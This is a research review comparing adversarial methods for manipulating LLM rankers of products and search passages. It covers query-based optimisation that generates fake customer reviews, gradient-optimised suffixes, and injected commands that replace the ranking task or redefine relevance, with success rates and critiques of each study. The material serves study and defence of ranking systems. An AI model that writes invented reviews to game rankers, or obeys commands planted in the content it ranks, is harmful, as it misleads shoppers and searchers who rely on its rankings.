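With *p* at 0.8, the guarantee is 0.49 if *δ* is 0.5, but 0.11 if *δ* is 2. The paper does not estimate *δ*. The bound also applies to the continuous text, so it excludes any effectiveness the attack loses when that text is converted to real tokens.

In the query-based version, a language model receives the shopper's query, the data on all ten products and the name of the target, and drafts a case for ranking the target highly. The software adds the draft to the target's listing and queries the ranker. If the new ranking isn't close enough to the desired one, a language model revises the draft and the software tries again. CORE develops a single draft this way, while TAP develops several branches at once.

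The draft is either "reasoning" text, which compares the products step by step and concludes that the target is best, or "review" text, which makes a similar case in the past tense, as a customer who has bought the product. The same model usually writes the draft, revises it and ranks the products. Using the same model helps but isn't essential. Reasoning text reached first place on GPT-4o 81 per cent of the time when GPT-4o revised it, and 74 per cent when Grok 3 did.

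The rule for stopping is unclear. The paper's main text describes a threshold of 0.7 for the similarity between the current and desired rankings, but gives no formula for similarity. An appendix describes the threshold as a limit on how far the text may depart from the original item. If the measure were Kendall's tau, moving the target from last of ten products to seventh, with the others in their original order, would give 0.73 and end the search. The target often reached first place, which suggests that Jin and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to the target's position.

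### ProductBench and the promotion rates

Jin and colleagues tested CORE on ProductBench, a dataset they built from Amazon that covers 3,000 products in 15 categories. Each product comes with the ten items that Amazon's search returned for it, and the target is always the item in tenth place. The rankers received these lists as structured data through the models' APIs, so the tests did not involve any live shopping assistant.

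With the most effective form of text, the target reached the top five in 91.4 per cent of trials on average, the top three in 86.6 per cent and first place in 80.3 per cent. For home and kitchen products, the first-place rates were:

| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, review | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| CORE, reasoning | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
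| CORE, string | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| TAP, prepared on Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 29.5% | 34.5% | 29.5% |

The last row's comparison of TAP with CORE is unfair. Large commercial models wrote CORE's reasoning and review texts using feedback from the ranker under attack. A small open model wrote the TAP texts without feedback from these rankers, although TAP could have queried them as CORE did. That model may also have handled TAP's long prompts poorly.

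A closer test of CORE under similar limits is to give the other three rankers the text that GPT-4o wrote for itself as the ranker, unchanged. In this test, the first-place rate was 58 to 68 per cent for review text and 55 to 63 per cent for reasoning text. These rates are still about twice TAP's, but GPT-4o is also a much better writer than Llama-3.1-8B.

Jin and colleagues report that without added text, the target reached the top five in 0.0 per cent of trials for every model and category. They explain that the rankers largely follow the order of the search results. Rankers do favour early items, but it would be remarkable if none of the four ever moved a tenth result into the top five. The paper also says that the "original ranking" served as the baseline. If that means Amazon's order, the rate is zero by definition and doesn't show how the models rank unaltered listings.

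The results for gibberish are also hard to reconcile with other work. In the same comparison, STS text prepared on Llama-3.1-8B put the last product first in about 30 to 34 per cent of trials. But when Xing and colleagues shuffled the lists, they found little sign that STS helped, even on Llama-3.1-8B itself. ProductBench keeps the target in the same position, and the paper describes no shuffling, so its rates may not hold for other list orders.

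Jin and colleagues did vary the order in one experiment, using lists of three products in which one had a review text, one a reasoning text and one a string. On GPT-4o, the product with the reasoning text came first in 68 per cent of trials when it was at the top of the prompt and the product with the review text was at the bottom. When those two were swapped, it came first in 19 per cent. So position still mattered a great deal when all the products had optimised texts. The experiment also shows a limit on the promotion rates, which apply when only one seller is cheating, because if all ten did, only one could come first.

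CORE succeeded at similar rates outside shopping. On 200 queries from MS MARCO, a standard collection for document search, reasoning text put the last passage first in 75 to 81 per cent of trials. On lists of travel itineraries, it put the last item first in 69 to 76 per cent.

The University of Illinois laboratory behind CORE says on its project page that TopCited.AI, a commercial service for improving visibility in AI-generated answers, grew out of this line of work. The laboratory may therefore benefit if CORE appears effective. The only outside article listed on the page explains the method but does not repeat the experiments. A test by another group would be especially useful because there are open questions about the baseline and the list order.

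### Attacks that never query the victim

Some attackers can't query the target system at all. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who doesn't know which model the system uses, what other documents it holds or what users will ask. Unlike the other attacks, theirs works against an embedding-based retriever instead of an LLM ranker, and it hides a document instead of promoting it.

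The attacker uses a substitute model *g* to compute embeddings. Another language model reads the document and writes several queries that users might ask. The attack then alternates between two GCG searches. One changes a few tokens added to the document so that its embedding moves away from the closest query. The other changes the queries so that they move back towards the document. Together they approximate

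$$\min_{d'}\ \max_{X\in\mathcal X}\ \operatorname{sim}\big(g(d'),\,g(X)\big)$$

where *d*′ is the altered document, 𝒳 is the set of texts on its topic, and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Without the second search, the added tokens might only work against the exact wording of the sample queries. If even the closest text on the topic is far from the document, a real user's query should be too.

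Li and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to other retrievers because good embedding models all tend to group texts by topic. They checked this on 240 generated texts about 24 topics, and most topics formed clear clusters. From this they derive a theorem that a document moved outside its topic cluster in the substitute model will probably also be outside it in the victim model.

The theorem seems to assume part of what it needs to prove. A text that really is about something else will look that way to both models. But the altered document still has its original content, and the added tokens may exploit an error that only the substitute makes. The case for transfer therefore depends on the experiments. Li and colleagues report that the same added tokens work against several popular retrievers.

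Promoting an item without any queries is probably harder than hiding a document. An attacker can hide a document by moving it in any direction away from a topic, whereas a promoted item has to beat particular competitors to reach first place, and a listwise ranker takes their texts as input alongside the target's. The Sonar test is a closer example of promotion without feedback from the victim, but the attacker model had already practised on the same products and the same query with GPT-4 Turbo.

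### Comparing the requirements

| Method | What the attacker needs | Victim rankings per item | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Access to the ranker, with the target in the list | Up to about 140 | Readable praise and requests to the ranker |
| TAP, as tested on Sonar | Access to a different ranker | None during the search | The same |
| CORE, query-based | Access to the ranker, the query and the competitors' texts | About 3 to 5 on average | A comparison or customer review |
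| CORE, shadow model | An open model and a few of the ranker's answers | A few | Gibberish |
| Li and colleagues | The document and a substitute model | None | A few added tokens, which hide the item |

Jin and colleagues estimate that a query-based attack costs 1 to 6 cents per item. This may be too low. They count about 1,300 tokens per round for GPT-4o, but the ranker's input includes ten product listings, and one listing printed in the paper is several hundred words long. An attack would still be cheap at several times the estimated price.

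Time may be a bigger obstacle for a real seller. The researchers controlled the whole prompt and could rank a changed list immediately, whereas a seller would have to publish each version of the page and wait for the service to read it again. The seller could avoid the wait by testing privately through a model's API, but would then have to guess the shop's prompt.

### Why fluent text can still be false

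A language model generates likely next words, so its text usually has low perplexity before any search begins. TAP and CORE's query-based version get readable text this way, without the readability penalties that StealthRank and RAF use. Jin and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 32 for review text, compared with 31 for ordinary listings, 72 for reasoning text and 1,500 for strings. Twenty people judged review text almost as fluent as ordinary listings, and suspected manipulation in 18 per cent of the reviews and 12 per cent of the listings.

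A likely sentence can still be false, as RAF's invented book prize showed. CORE makes invention almost inevitable because it gives the model only the product data and asks for a review by someone who has bought the product. In one printed example, the model invents a customer who has tested an air fryer for six months, describes the family's reactions and dismisses several named rivals.

The search measures only the ranking, so its feedback doesn't correct invented claims. Pfrommer and colleagues explicitly allowed their attacker model to make false claims. One of its texts mentions a beard trimmer's reduced price, which is on the product page, but also says that other trimmers are inferior, which the page doesn't support.

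CORE's promotion rates, like RAF's results, don't distinguish errors of judgement from reasonable choices based on false information. Jin and colleagues also told the rankers to use only the product data in the prompt, so the rankers couldn't check the review against an outside source.

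## How much promotion survives a change of model or prompt

A seller who tunes a product description on their own model may guess wrong about the shop's ranking system, which could use another model or the same model with another prompt. Researchers test model transfer by giving the finished text to a model that was not used to optimise it. They test prompt transfer by keeping the model and changing only the prompt. Text can pass one test and fail the other. Most of the rank gains reported in the original STS, StealthRank and RAF papers come from tests that changed neither the model nor the prompt.

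### From one model to another

Xing and colleagues tuned RAF and StealthRank texts on Llama-3.1-8B to promote cameras, then tested them on four other rankers. The table also includes their results for text tuned directly on each ranker. All figures are mean ranks in shuffled lists of ten.

| Ranker | RAF, tuned on Llama | RAF, tuned on this ranker | StealthRank, tuned on Llama | StealthRank, tuned on this ranker |
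|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 | 5.78 | 4.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 | 6.71 | 6.10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 | 5.26 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | – | 5.95 | – |

Text that RAF tuned on Llama worked almost as well on the three other open models. On Vicuna-7B, it beat text tuned on Vicuna itself by 0.7 places. Llama may write better product copy, since RAF keeps the text readable by using the predictions of the model it tunes on. Or the results may vary by that much between runs of the search, in which case the differences among the open models mean little.

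StealthRank's text dropped by up to 1.5 places on other models, which Xing and colleagues take as a sign that it overfits to the source model. But its mean rank on Llama was already 5.20, close to the middle of the list, so the text had barely promoted the item there.

The result on GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model, is harder to interpret. Xing and colleagues write that natural-sounding text retains "partial effectiveness" there, which would require the cameras' average rank to be worse than 5.76 without the text. Xing and colleagues did not measure this baseline but reason that it should be 5.5, which would mean the text made the cameras rank slightly worse.

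The average of 5.5 assumes that every camera takes a turn as the target and that the ranker lists all ten. If the ranker leaves two cameras off each list and each counts as eleventh place, the average is 5.8. If it leaves off five, the average is 7.0. RAF's result could therefore be a small loss, no change or a gain of more than one place, and ranking the unedited lists with GPT-5.1 would have shown which.

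The differences could also be due to chance. When ten cameras are ranked ten times each, the mean of 100 random ranks typically differs from the expected 5.5 by about 0.3, which is more than the gap between RAF and the baseline or between RAF and StealthRank. The figures therefore don't establish even partial effectiveness. They fit better with the caveat in the same paragraph of the paper, where Xing and colleagues say that they do not claim RAF reliably compromises closed rankers and that robust attacks on such rankers are an open problem.

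The test covers one product category and one closed model, a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025. None of the rankers in the STS, StealthRank, CORE or GEO-BENCH experiments is newer than that model.

### One protocol for fifteen methods

Nimase and colleagues built GEO-BENCH because each attack had been tested with its own products, prompt and measure of success, which made the published gains hard to compare. The benchmark covers fifteen methods. Three are the gradient attacks STS, StealthRank and RAF. Two are black-box attacks, TAP and a "zero-shot" attack in which a language model writes one persuasive snippet without feedback. The other ten are plain rewriting styles, such as adding statistics or quotations, which GPT-4o-mini applies without access to the ranker.

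The test set has 83 lists of seven to ten items, and each item serves once as the target, which gives 729 targets. More than half of the targets come from shortened versions of the product pages that Pfrommer and colleagues collected. The rest come from four smaller datasets, including the catalogues released with STS. Nimase and colleagues average the results within each dataset and then weight the five datasets equally, so that the largest doesn't dominate.

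The main ranker is Llama-3.1-8B. It receives a request such as "I am looking for a blender", followed by the numbered items, and has to rank all of them. It ranks each list in ten random orders, and the target's median rank counts as the result. The measure of promotion is normalized rank gain (NRG):

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\frac{r_b-r_a}{L-1}$$

Here *r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>a</sub> are the target's median ranks before and after the edit, and *L* is the length of the list. An item that rises from eighth to fifth in a list of ten has an NRG of 3/9, or 0.33. A rise from last to first gives 1, no movement gives 0, and a fall gives a negative number.

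When every item takes a turn as the target, even an attack that always reached first place would average about 0.5 rather than 1. An item that already ranks first can't gain anything, and one that starts in the middle can gain only half the list.

NRG measures movement, not mistakes, and a bare request for a blender sets no criterion, such as price, that the new order could violate.

### Gains under an unfamiliar prompt

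The gradient attacks in this benchmark have access to the ranker's weights but not its prompt. Nimase and colleagues ran each attack's released code on Llama-3.1-8B using the prompt supplied with the code, then tested the resulting text under the benchmark's prompt. RAF, for example, searched for text that would make the model begin a list in JSON, a structured data format, but the benchmark's prompt specifies an ordinary numbered list.

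| Method | NRG (95% interval) | Places gained in a list of ten | Targets moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets only) | 0.013 (0.000 to 0.022) | 0.1 | 0% |
| RAF | 0.026 (0.016 to 0.036) | 0.2 | 6% |
| StealthRank | 0.031 (0.012 to 0.051) | 0.3 | 10% |
| Zero-shot snippet | 0.053 (0.043 to 0.064) | 0.5 | 7% |
| Best plain rewrite | 0.125 (0.091 to 0.157) | 1.1 | 22% |
| TAP | 0.179 (0.157 to 0.200) | 1.6 | 24% |

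The best plain rewrite, a style called Content Improvement, combines several other styles and beat StealthRank by 0.094 (95 per cent interval 0.061 to 0.130). TAP's lead over Content Improvement is less certain. Comparing every pair of methods takes 276 tests, some of which would look significant by chance, and the lead was no longer significant after correcting for this.

TAP and the zero-shot attack used the same 8-billion-parameter model to write their text, but TAP gained more than three times as much because it used feedback from the ranker. Replacing the zero-shot attack's model with a 14-billion-parameter model or GPT-4o-mini did not improve its results, although a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse.

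The feedback also gave TAP an advantage over the other methods, because every ranking it received came from the prompt used in the final test. The benchmark therefore did not test how well TAP's text works under a different prompt. It did test the text in new list orders. TAP found text that ranked first in both of its trial orders for 61 per cent of targets, and 78 per cent of those still ranked first in the ten new orders.

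Computing effort doesn't explain TAP's lead over the gradient attacks. StealthRank's searches took about 430 GPU hours, RAF's about 400 and TAP's about 300, or roughly 35, 33 and 25 minutes per target. TAP needed 74 rankings per target on average, while a plain rewrite needs one call to a language model.

The methods also differ in how much text they may change. StealthRank adds 30 tokens, TAP may add up to 60 words, and a plain rewrite can replace the entire description. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a method can do better in such comparisons because it has more freedom to edit, rather than a better search algorithm. They propose specifying which parts of a text a method may change, what kinds of edit it may make, and what must stay intact. Under that rule, a fair comparison for StealthRank would be a 30-token snippet written by a person or a language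 model. The zero-shot attack, which is limited to 50 tokens, comes closest, and it did at least as well as the gradient attacks.

### How far to trust the low scores

STS's score is not comparable with the others in the table because its released code produced valid text only for the three catalogues that came with it, and every method did badly on those. On these three catalogues, TAP gained 0.050 and Content Improvement 0.052, each about four times STS's gain. Comparing the overall averages exaggerates this gap to a factor of ten or more.

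RAF's effect varies widely between datasets. It raised its targets by 0.18 on the shortened product pages, about as much as the strongest rewrites did, but lowered them on two other datasets. Weighting every target equally raises RAF's average from 0.026 to 0.097, which is above the zero-shot attack but below TAP and most of the leading rewrites. A shop with listings like those product pages would have more reason to worry about RAF than the 0.026 average suggests.

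Each gradient search also ran with only one random seed. These searches are erratic, so another seed could have produced noticeably better or worse text. The intervals in the table cover variation between lists but not between runs.

The most important limit is that no gradient attack had access to the deployed prompt. Nimase and colleagues suggest that tuning on that prompt, or on many prompts at once, might close the gap. RAF's original results give this some support. On the three STS catalogues, with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, Xing and colleagues reported a mean rank of 3.69. If the products started at 5.5 on average, that is an NRG of about 0.20. In the benchmark, RAF gained 0.02 with the same model and catalogues. Both teams shuffled the products, so list order can't easily account for a tenfold difference. The prompt is an obvious possible explanation, although the two tests also differed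 in formatting and in some search settings.

### The same texts with two different scores

For a more direct comparison with StealthRank, Nimase and colleagues twice scored the texts that its released code had produced for Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same ranker both times, first with StealthRank's own evaluation script and then with the benchmark's protocol.

| Dataset | StealthRank's own script | Benchmark protocol |
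|---|---|---|
| Shortened product pages | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Three STS catalogues | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Shortened advertising texts | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Four catalogues from the STS code | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Mixed products and articles | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

StealthRank's published results seem to hold under its own conditions. Tang and colleagues reported a mean rank of 1.46 on the three STS catalogues, which would be an NRG of about 0.45 from a starting average of 5.5, and the script gave 0.43. Under other conditions, the gain fell from nearly four places to about a quarter of a place.

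The two tests differed in several ways. StealthRank's script formats the prompt for Llama-2 instead of Llama-3.1, and it lays out the products and words the query differently. The benchmark also takes the median over ten list orders. Nimase and colleagues did not change these one at a time, so they don't attribute the drop to any of them.

Using the median could by itself have a large effect. Suppose the items are listed in ten different orders, and an item that normally ranks eighth moves to first in four of them when the text is added but stays eighth in the other six. Its mean rank improves from 8 to 5.2 while its median stays at 8, so the median would miss the attack's success in those four orders.

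A second experiment makes it less likely that a mismatch in format between the search and the test caused most of the drop. The StealthRank row in the earlier table comes from a new search that used the correct Llama-3.1 format, as the test did. If the mismatch had caused most of the drop, removing it should have restored much of the gain, but the gain was 0.031, compared with 0.051 for the texts from the unmodified code. The Llama-2 format could still have inflated the original scores by making the ranker easier to manipulate.

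The target's position in the list is another possible cause, but the papers disagree about what that position was. Tang and colleagues say that StealthRank's target was last during the search but in a random position during the evaluation. However, Xing and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for always putting the target last, and Nimase and colleagues found that the released code shuffles the list during the search. Xing and colleagues' criticism is also wrong for STS, because the prompt that Kumar and Lakkaraju print has the ColdBrew Master third, and they ran evaluations on shuffled lists too.

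Later changes to the StealthRank code might explain some of the confusion, but it is still surprising because the StealthRank, RAF and GEO-BENCH papers share a co-author, Xiyang Hu. GEO-BENCH's results count against methods he helped to design, so bias in favour of those methods seems unlikely, but another team might have set up the attacks differently.

### Other rankers under the same prompt

Nimase and colleagues also tested model transfer by giving the edited texts to three more LLM rankers without changing the prompt. The table shows the NRG for each ranker.

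| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |

TAP's text kept about nine-tenths of its gain on Qwen and half on GPT-4o-mini, although its search had used only Llama. The gradient attacks had little gain to lose when the model changed. In the benchmark, most of RAF's promotion had already disappeared on Llama itself. Most of it survived in the camera experiment, which changed the model but apparently kept the prompt. There, text tuned on Llama still put products at an average rank of 3.49 on Mistral. The two experiments suggest that RAF's text depends more on the prompt than on which small open model is used.

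Nimase and colleagues found that the methods come in much the same order of effectiveness on four LLM rankers, all models from 2024. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 between pairs of these rankers, though the order on a cross-encoder was quite different. A seller could therefore use one LLM ranker to choose a promising method for another, but could not predict the size of the gain.

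The plain rewrites look much weaker in an earlier benchmark. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested them on product recommendations and on questions about web pages, news and debates. With GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, Content Improvement raised retail products by 0.18 places and averaged less than a tenth of a place over all six subject areas. In GEO-BENCH, the same style gained about 0.7 places with the same ranker. *C-SEO Bench* reports a statistically significant gain in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject.

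The two benchmarks use different prompts. Puerto and colleagues requested the five best products and used specific queries, such as real Amazon searches, while Nimase and colleagues requested a full ranking and replaced the queries with a bare product type. A vague query gives the ranker less information about what the shopper wants, so polished writing may count for more. If so, part of the gain in GEO-BENCH depends on the wording of the query and would shrink for shoppers who say what they want.

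A change of model could also reverse the effect of a rewrite. Puerto and colleagues tested a rewriting style that adds a summary for the language model at the top of the page. This style raised retail products by 0.36 places on GPT-4o-mini and lowered them by 0.32 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the rewriting styles produced a significant gain on Haiku.

### When several sellers edit at once

All of these gains apply when only one seller edits its text and the competitors leave theirs alone. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on lists of retail products and video games, Puerto and colleagues also varied the number of sellers adopting the same rewriting style from one to all ten in a list. The average gain per adopter was highest for the earliest adopters and fell steadily towards zero as the others joined.

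Ten products share ten places, so they can't all move up, even if every seller edits its text. Suppose an edit lifts every edited product above every unedited one, and otherwise leaves the order to chance. If *k* of *n* products are edited, they rise (*n* − *k*)/2 places on average, and the others fall an average of *k*/2.

| Sellers who edit, out of ten | Average gain for those who edit | Average loss for the others |
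|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

Each seller's incentive to edit stays the same even as the gain shrinks. In this example, the first seller to edit moves from an average rank of 5.5 to first place, an improvement of 4.5 places. The last seller to edit also improves by 4.5 places, from tenth to an average of 5.5. Once everyone has edited, no seller is better off than at the start, despite the effort all of them have spent.

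In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) planted handwritten instructions on web pages to make a search model favour one product. When all the sellers did this, their products received fewer recommendations overall than when none did. They ran a similar test with plugins, outside tools that a model can choose to use. When several plugins carried competing attacks, Claude chose only a neutral plugin or none at all. GPT-4 rarely chose the neutral plugin, but also selected the attacking ones less often overall.

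This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody attacked. Hu (2025) studies when sellers who meet repeatedly might refrain from attacking, in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*. In the basic model, two sellers split a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse, customers lose trust, and the sellers split a market worth only *β*.

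Each seller holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later period. Holding back pays if the sellers care enough about the future, meaning that they value the next period's profit at no less than a fraction *δ*\* of this period's:

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

The numerator reflects the immediate profit from a surprise attack, and the denominator reflects how much the attacker loses once the other side retaliates. When *c* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.45 for attacks that succeed 20 per cent of the time, 0.62 at 50 per cent and 0.58 at 90 per cent.

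A partial defence can therefore backfire. Sellers who value the next period at 0.6 of the present one would not attack if attacks worked 90 per cent of the time, because mutual attacks would ruin the market. If a filter cut the success rate to 50 per cent, retaliation would do less damage and the same sellers would attack. They would again not attack if the rate fell to 20 per cent.

Hu also considers attackers who can choose how strong to make their attacks. With the same numbers, the most profitable success rate is about 0.56, so a filter that capped the rate at 0.6 would change nothing. The cap would have to be below about 0.38 to deter attacks.

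This result assumes that both sellers' attacks succeed at the same rate, so a seller who chooses a weaker attack also faces weaker retaliation. A real competitor would have no reason to weaken its attack in response. The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings and traffic, and that this would make cooperation harder to sustain.

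The success rates that Hu derives from StealthRank are too high. He converts the published mean ranks with the formula (*K* − *r̄*)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the length of the list and *r̄* is the mean rank, which gives values of 0.80 to 0.95. But the formula would also give an unedited product with an average rank of 5.5 out of ten a success rate of 0.5, even though no attack took place. Hu uses these values in the model as the chance that an attack changed the outcome, but the formula measures only where the product ended up.

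As a rough alternative, GEO-BENCH reports the share of targets that each method moved to first place, which was 10 per cent for StealthRank. In Hu's model, a surprise attack earns *p*/2 − *c* in the first period, where *p* is the success rate and *c* is the cost as a share of the market's value. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the attack pays only if it costs less than 5 per cent of that value. If the market yields $10,000 in profit per period, the limit is $500. Hu notes that Pfrommer and colleagues spent between about $15 and $450 on whole sets of experiments, so a low success rate does not deter sellers when each attempt costs so little.

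## Which rankers resist, and what they respond to

Optimised text can mix odd tokens, commands and product claims, so a gain in rank doesn't show which of these moved the ranker. Handwritten injections are easier to interpret because they consist of a command and give no reason to think the item fits the query. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the two injections described earlier, one that replaces the ranking task and one that redefines relevance. Yin and colleagues repeated the tests on more models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

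### Ranking format and model size

Both teams used web-search passages that human assessors had graded for relevance. In each trial by Yin and colleagues, the ranker first compared two passages (pairwise) or four (setwise and listwise) with no injection. The researchers then added a command to a passage that had not come first and ran the ranker again. The attack success rate is the share of valid answers that then put that passage first. Each figure below comes from up to 4,096 trials with the command at the end of the passage.

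| Ranker | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 75% | 76% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
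| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid answers |

The ranking format matters mainly for the smaller models. Qwen3-8B followed the redefinition in 84 per cent of setwise trials but only 8 per cent of pairwise ones, while Llama-3.3-70B followed it almost every time in every format. Switching a large model from listwise to pairwise ranking therefore gives little protection.

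The table omits task replacement in the listwise format because the original command contained an error that led to invalid answers. Yin and colleagues corrected the command after consulting Qian and colleagues, so it no longer matches the one used in the other formats. Invalid answers also make some of the original figures less reliable. Qian and colleagues report 95 per cent success for Gemma-3-27B in one listwise test, but only 256 answers were valid. Elsewhere the two sets of results agree well, differing by less than six percentage points on average for pairwise and setwise ranking.

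Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, and Yin and colleagues broadly confirmed this. The trend is clearest for redefined relevance in the setwise and listwise formats. But there are large exceptions. In the pairwise format, the redefinition worked on Qwen3-0.6B 75 per cent of the time and on the larger Qwen3-1.7B only 3 per cent. It also worked less often on Gemma-3-27B than on Gemma-3-12B, at 71 against 92 per cent.

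The trend may arise because a model has to understand a command before it can obey it. Small models may often fail to apply a new definition of relevance, which is a subtler request than replacing the task. On this view, larger models are more vulnerable only because they are usually better at following instructions. Pfrommer and colleagues gave a similar reason for their large gains on GPT-4 Turbo.

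Qian and colleagues found the opposite in one test, where the larger model resisted the attack better. They took ten search queries on trending topics and the top ten Google results for each, then added a command to the page that the ranker had placed last. Over eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the page rose by an average of 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with Llama-3-70B. The test used only ten queries, and the standard deviations are often as large as the averages, but it is the experiment closest to one seller editing one page in a list of ten. Neither team explains the reversal. Web pages are much longer than the passages in the main tests, which could weaken the attack on both models but doesn't by itself explain why the page rose less with the larger one.

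### Where the command sits, and how long the passage is

Qian and colleagues tested four models and describe the attack as insensitive to position. Yin and colleagues found that this holds for most models in pairwise ranking, but moving the text redefining relevance from the end of the passage to the start cut its success on Qwen3-32B from 95 to 58 per cent. In setwise ranking, the attack usually worked better at the end, by about 20 percentage points for most Qwen3 models with redefined relevance and by 10 to 20 points for Gemma-3 with task replacement. Most optimised texts in the ranking literature are suffixes, so they are already placed where commands tend to work best.

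Passage length seems to matter too. Yin and colleagues ran the attacks on four specialised collections, covering biomedical papers, arguments, scientific claims and encyclopaedia entries. The encyclopaedia entries averaged 50 words and were the easiest to promote. Attacks succeeded less often on the arguments, which averaged 292 words, than on the biomedical texts, which averaged 161. A command makes up a larger share of a short text, and they suspect that this draws more of the model's attention to it. The scientific claims were an exception. They averaged 214 words, but attacks succeeded less often on them than on the longer arguments, perhaps because their relevance grades were only "yes" and "no", which changed how the candidate sets were built.

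The ordering of the models by susceptibility barely changed between subjects. A model's average attack success rate on web search correlated at 0.97 with its average on the specialised collections. An operator can therefore learn something about a ranker's susceptibility from general test data, but Yin and colleagues did not test persuasive product copy, so the correlation may not hold there.

### What the commands do to a whole ranking

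A high success rate need not ruin a ranking. If a command lifts one poor passage above another, the searcher loses nothing. Yin and colleagues therefore also measured normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten places, or nDCG@10. It adds up the relevance grades of the first ten items, counts later places for less, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} g^{*}_i/\log_2(i+1)}$$

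*g*<sub>i</sub> is the grade of the item in place *i*, and *g*\*<sub>i</sub> is the grade of the item that would be there in the ideal order. Some versions use 2<sup>g</sup> − 1 instead of the grade. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and 0 below that.

BM25, the word-matching formula, chose 100 passages per query, and the LLM reordered them by setwise ranking. Averaged over the two commands and two positions, the attacks had these effects on web search:

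| Ranker | nDCG@10 without attack | nDCG@10 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.70 |

BM25 alone scored 0.51, so most of these LLMs made its ranking worse. Qian and colleagues had reported similar drops, from 0.69 to 0.11 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.07 for Llama-3-70B.

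Yin and colleagues say that larger models' scores fall further under attack. In the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model also ends with a lower score than the smaller one, so it is more vulnerable. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest and largest dense models end with almost the same score, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, loses more mainly because it started higher.

The test altered every candidate that the assessors had graded as irrelevant and left the relevant ones alone. No single seller could do this, because it requires knowing which candidates are irrelevant and being able to edit all of them. Suppose ten equally relevant passages fill the top ten. If one irrelevant passage takes first place, nDCG@10 drops from 1 to 0.78, and if irrelevant passages take all ten places, it drops to 0. The reported losses are a bound on how badly a ranker can fail under mass attack,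 and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unlikely in practice. The success rates better reflect what a single seller could do, since each trial altered only one passage, but they come from sets of only two or four passages.

### Why Flan-T5 held out

Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole input at once, so each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The decoder then writes the answer. As far as their developers have disclosed, the other models in the tables are decoder-only, where each token can draw only on earlier ones.

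The attacks succeeded about 3 per cent of the time on each of two Flan-T5 models and 70 per cent of the time on Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over pairwise and setwise ranking, both commands and both positions. Yin and colleagues report 50 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B because their average includes the listwise results, which they leave out for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 could not produce a properly formatted list even without an attack, so the 0 per cent success rate against it in listwise ranking is not evidence of resistance.

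A ranker can also look robust because it makes little use of the passages' content. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B had low success rates too, about 7 per cent over the same conditions, but its nDCG@10 without an attack was 0.23, less than half that of BM25. Flan-T5-XL ranked about as well as Gemma-3-4B without an attack, so poor ranking ability can't explain its resistance.

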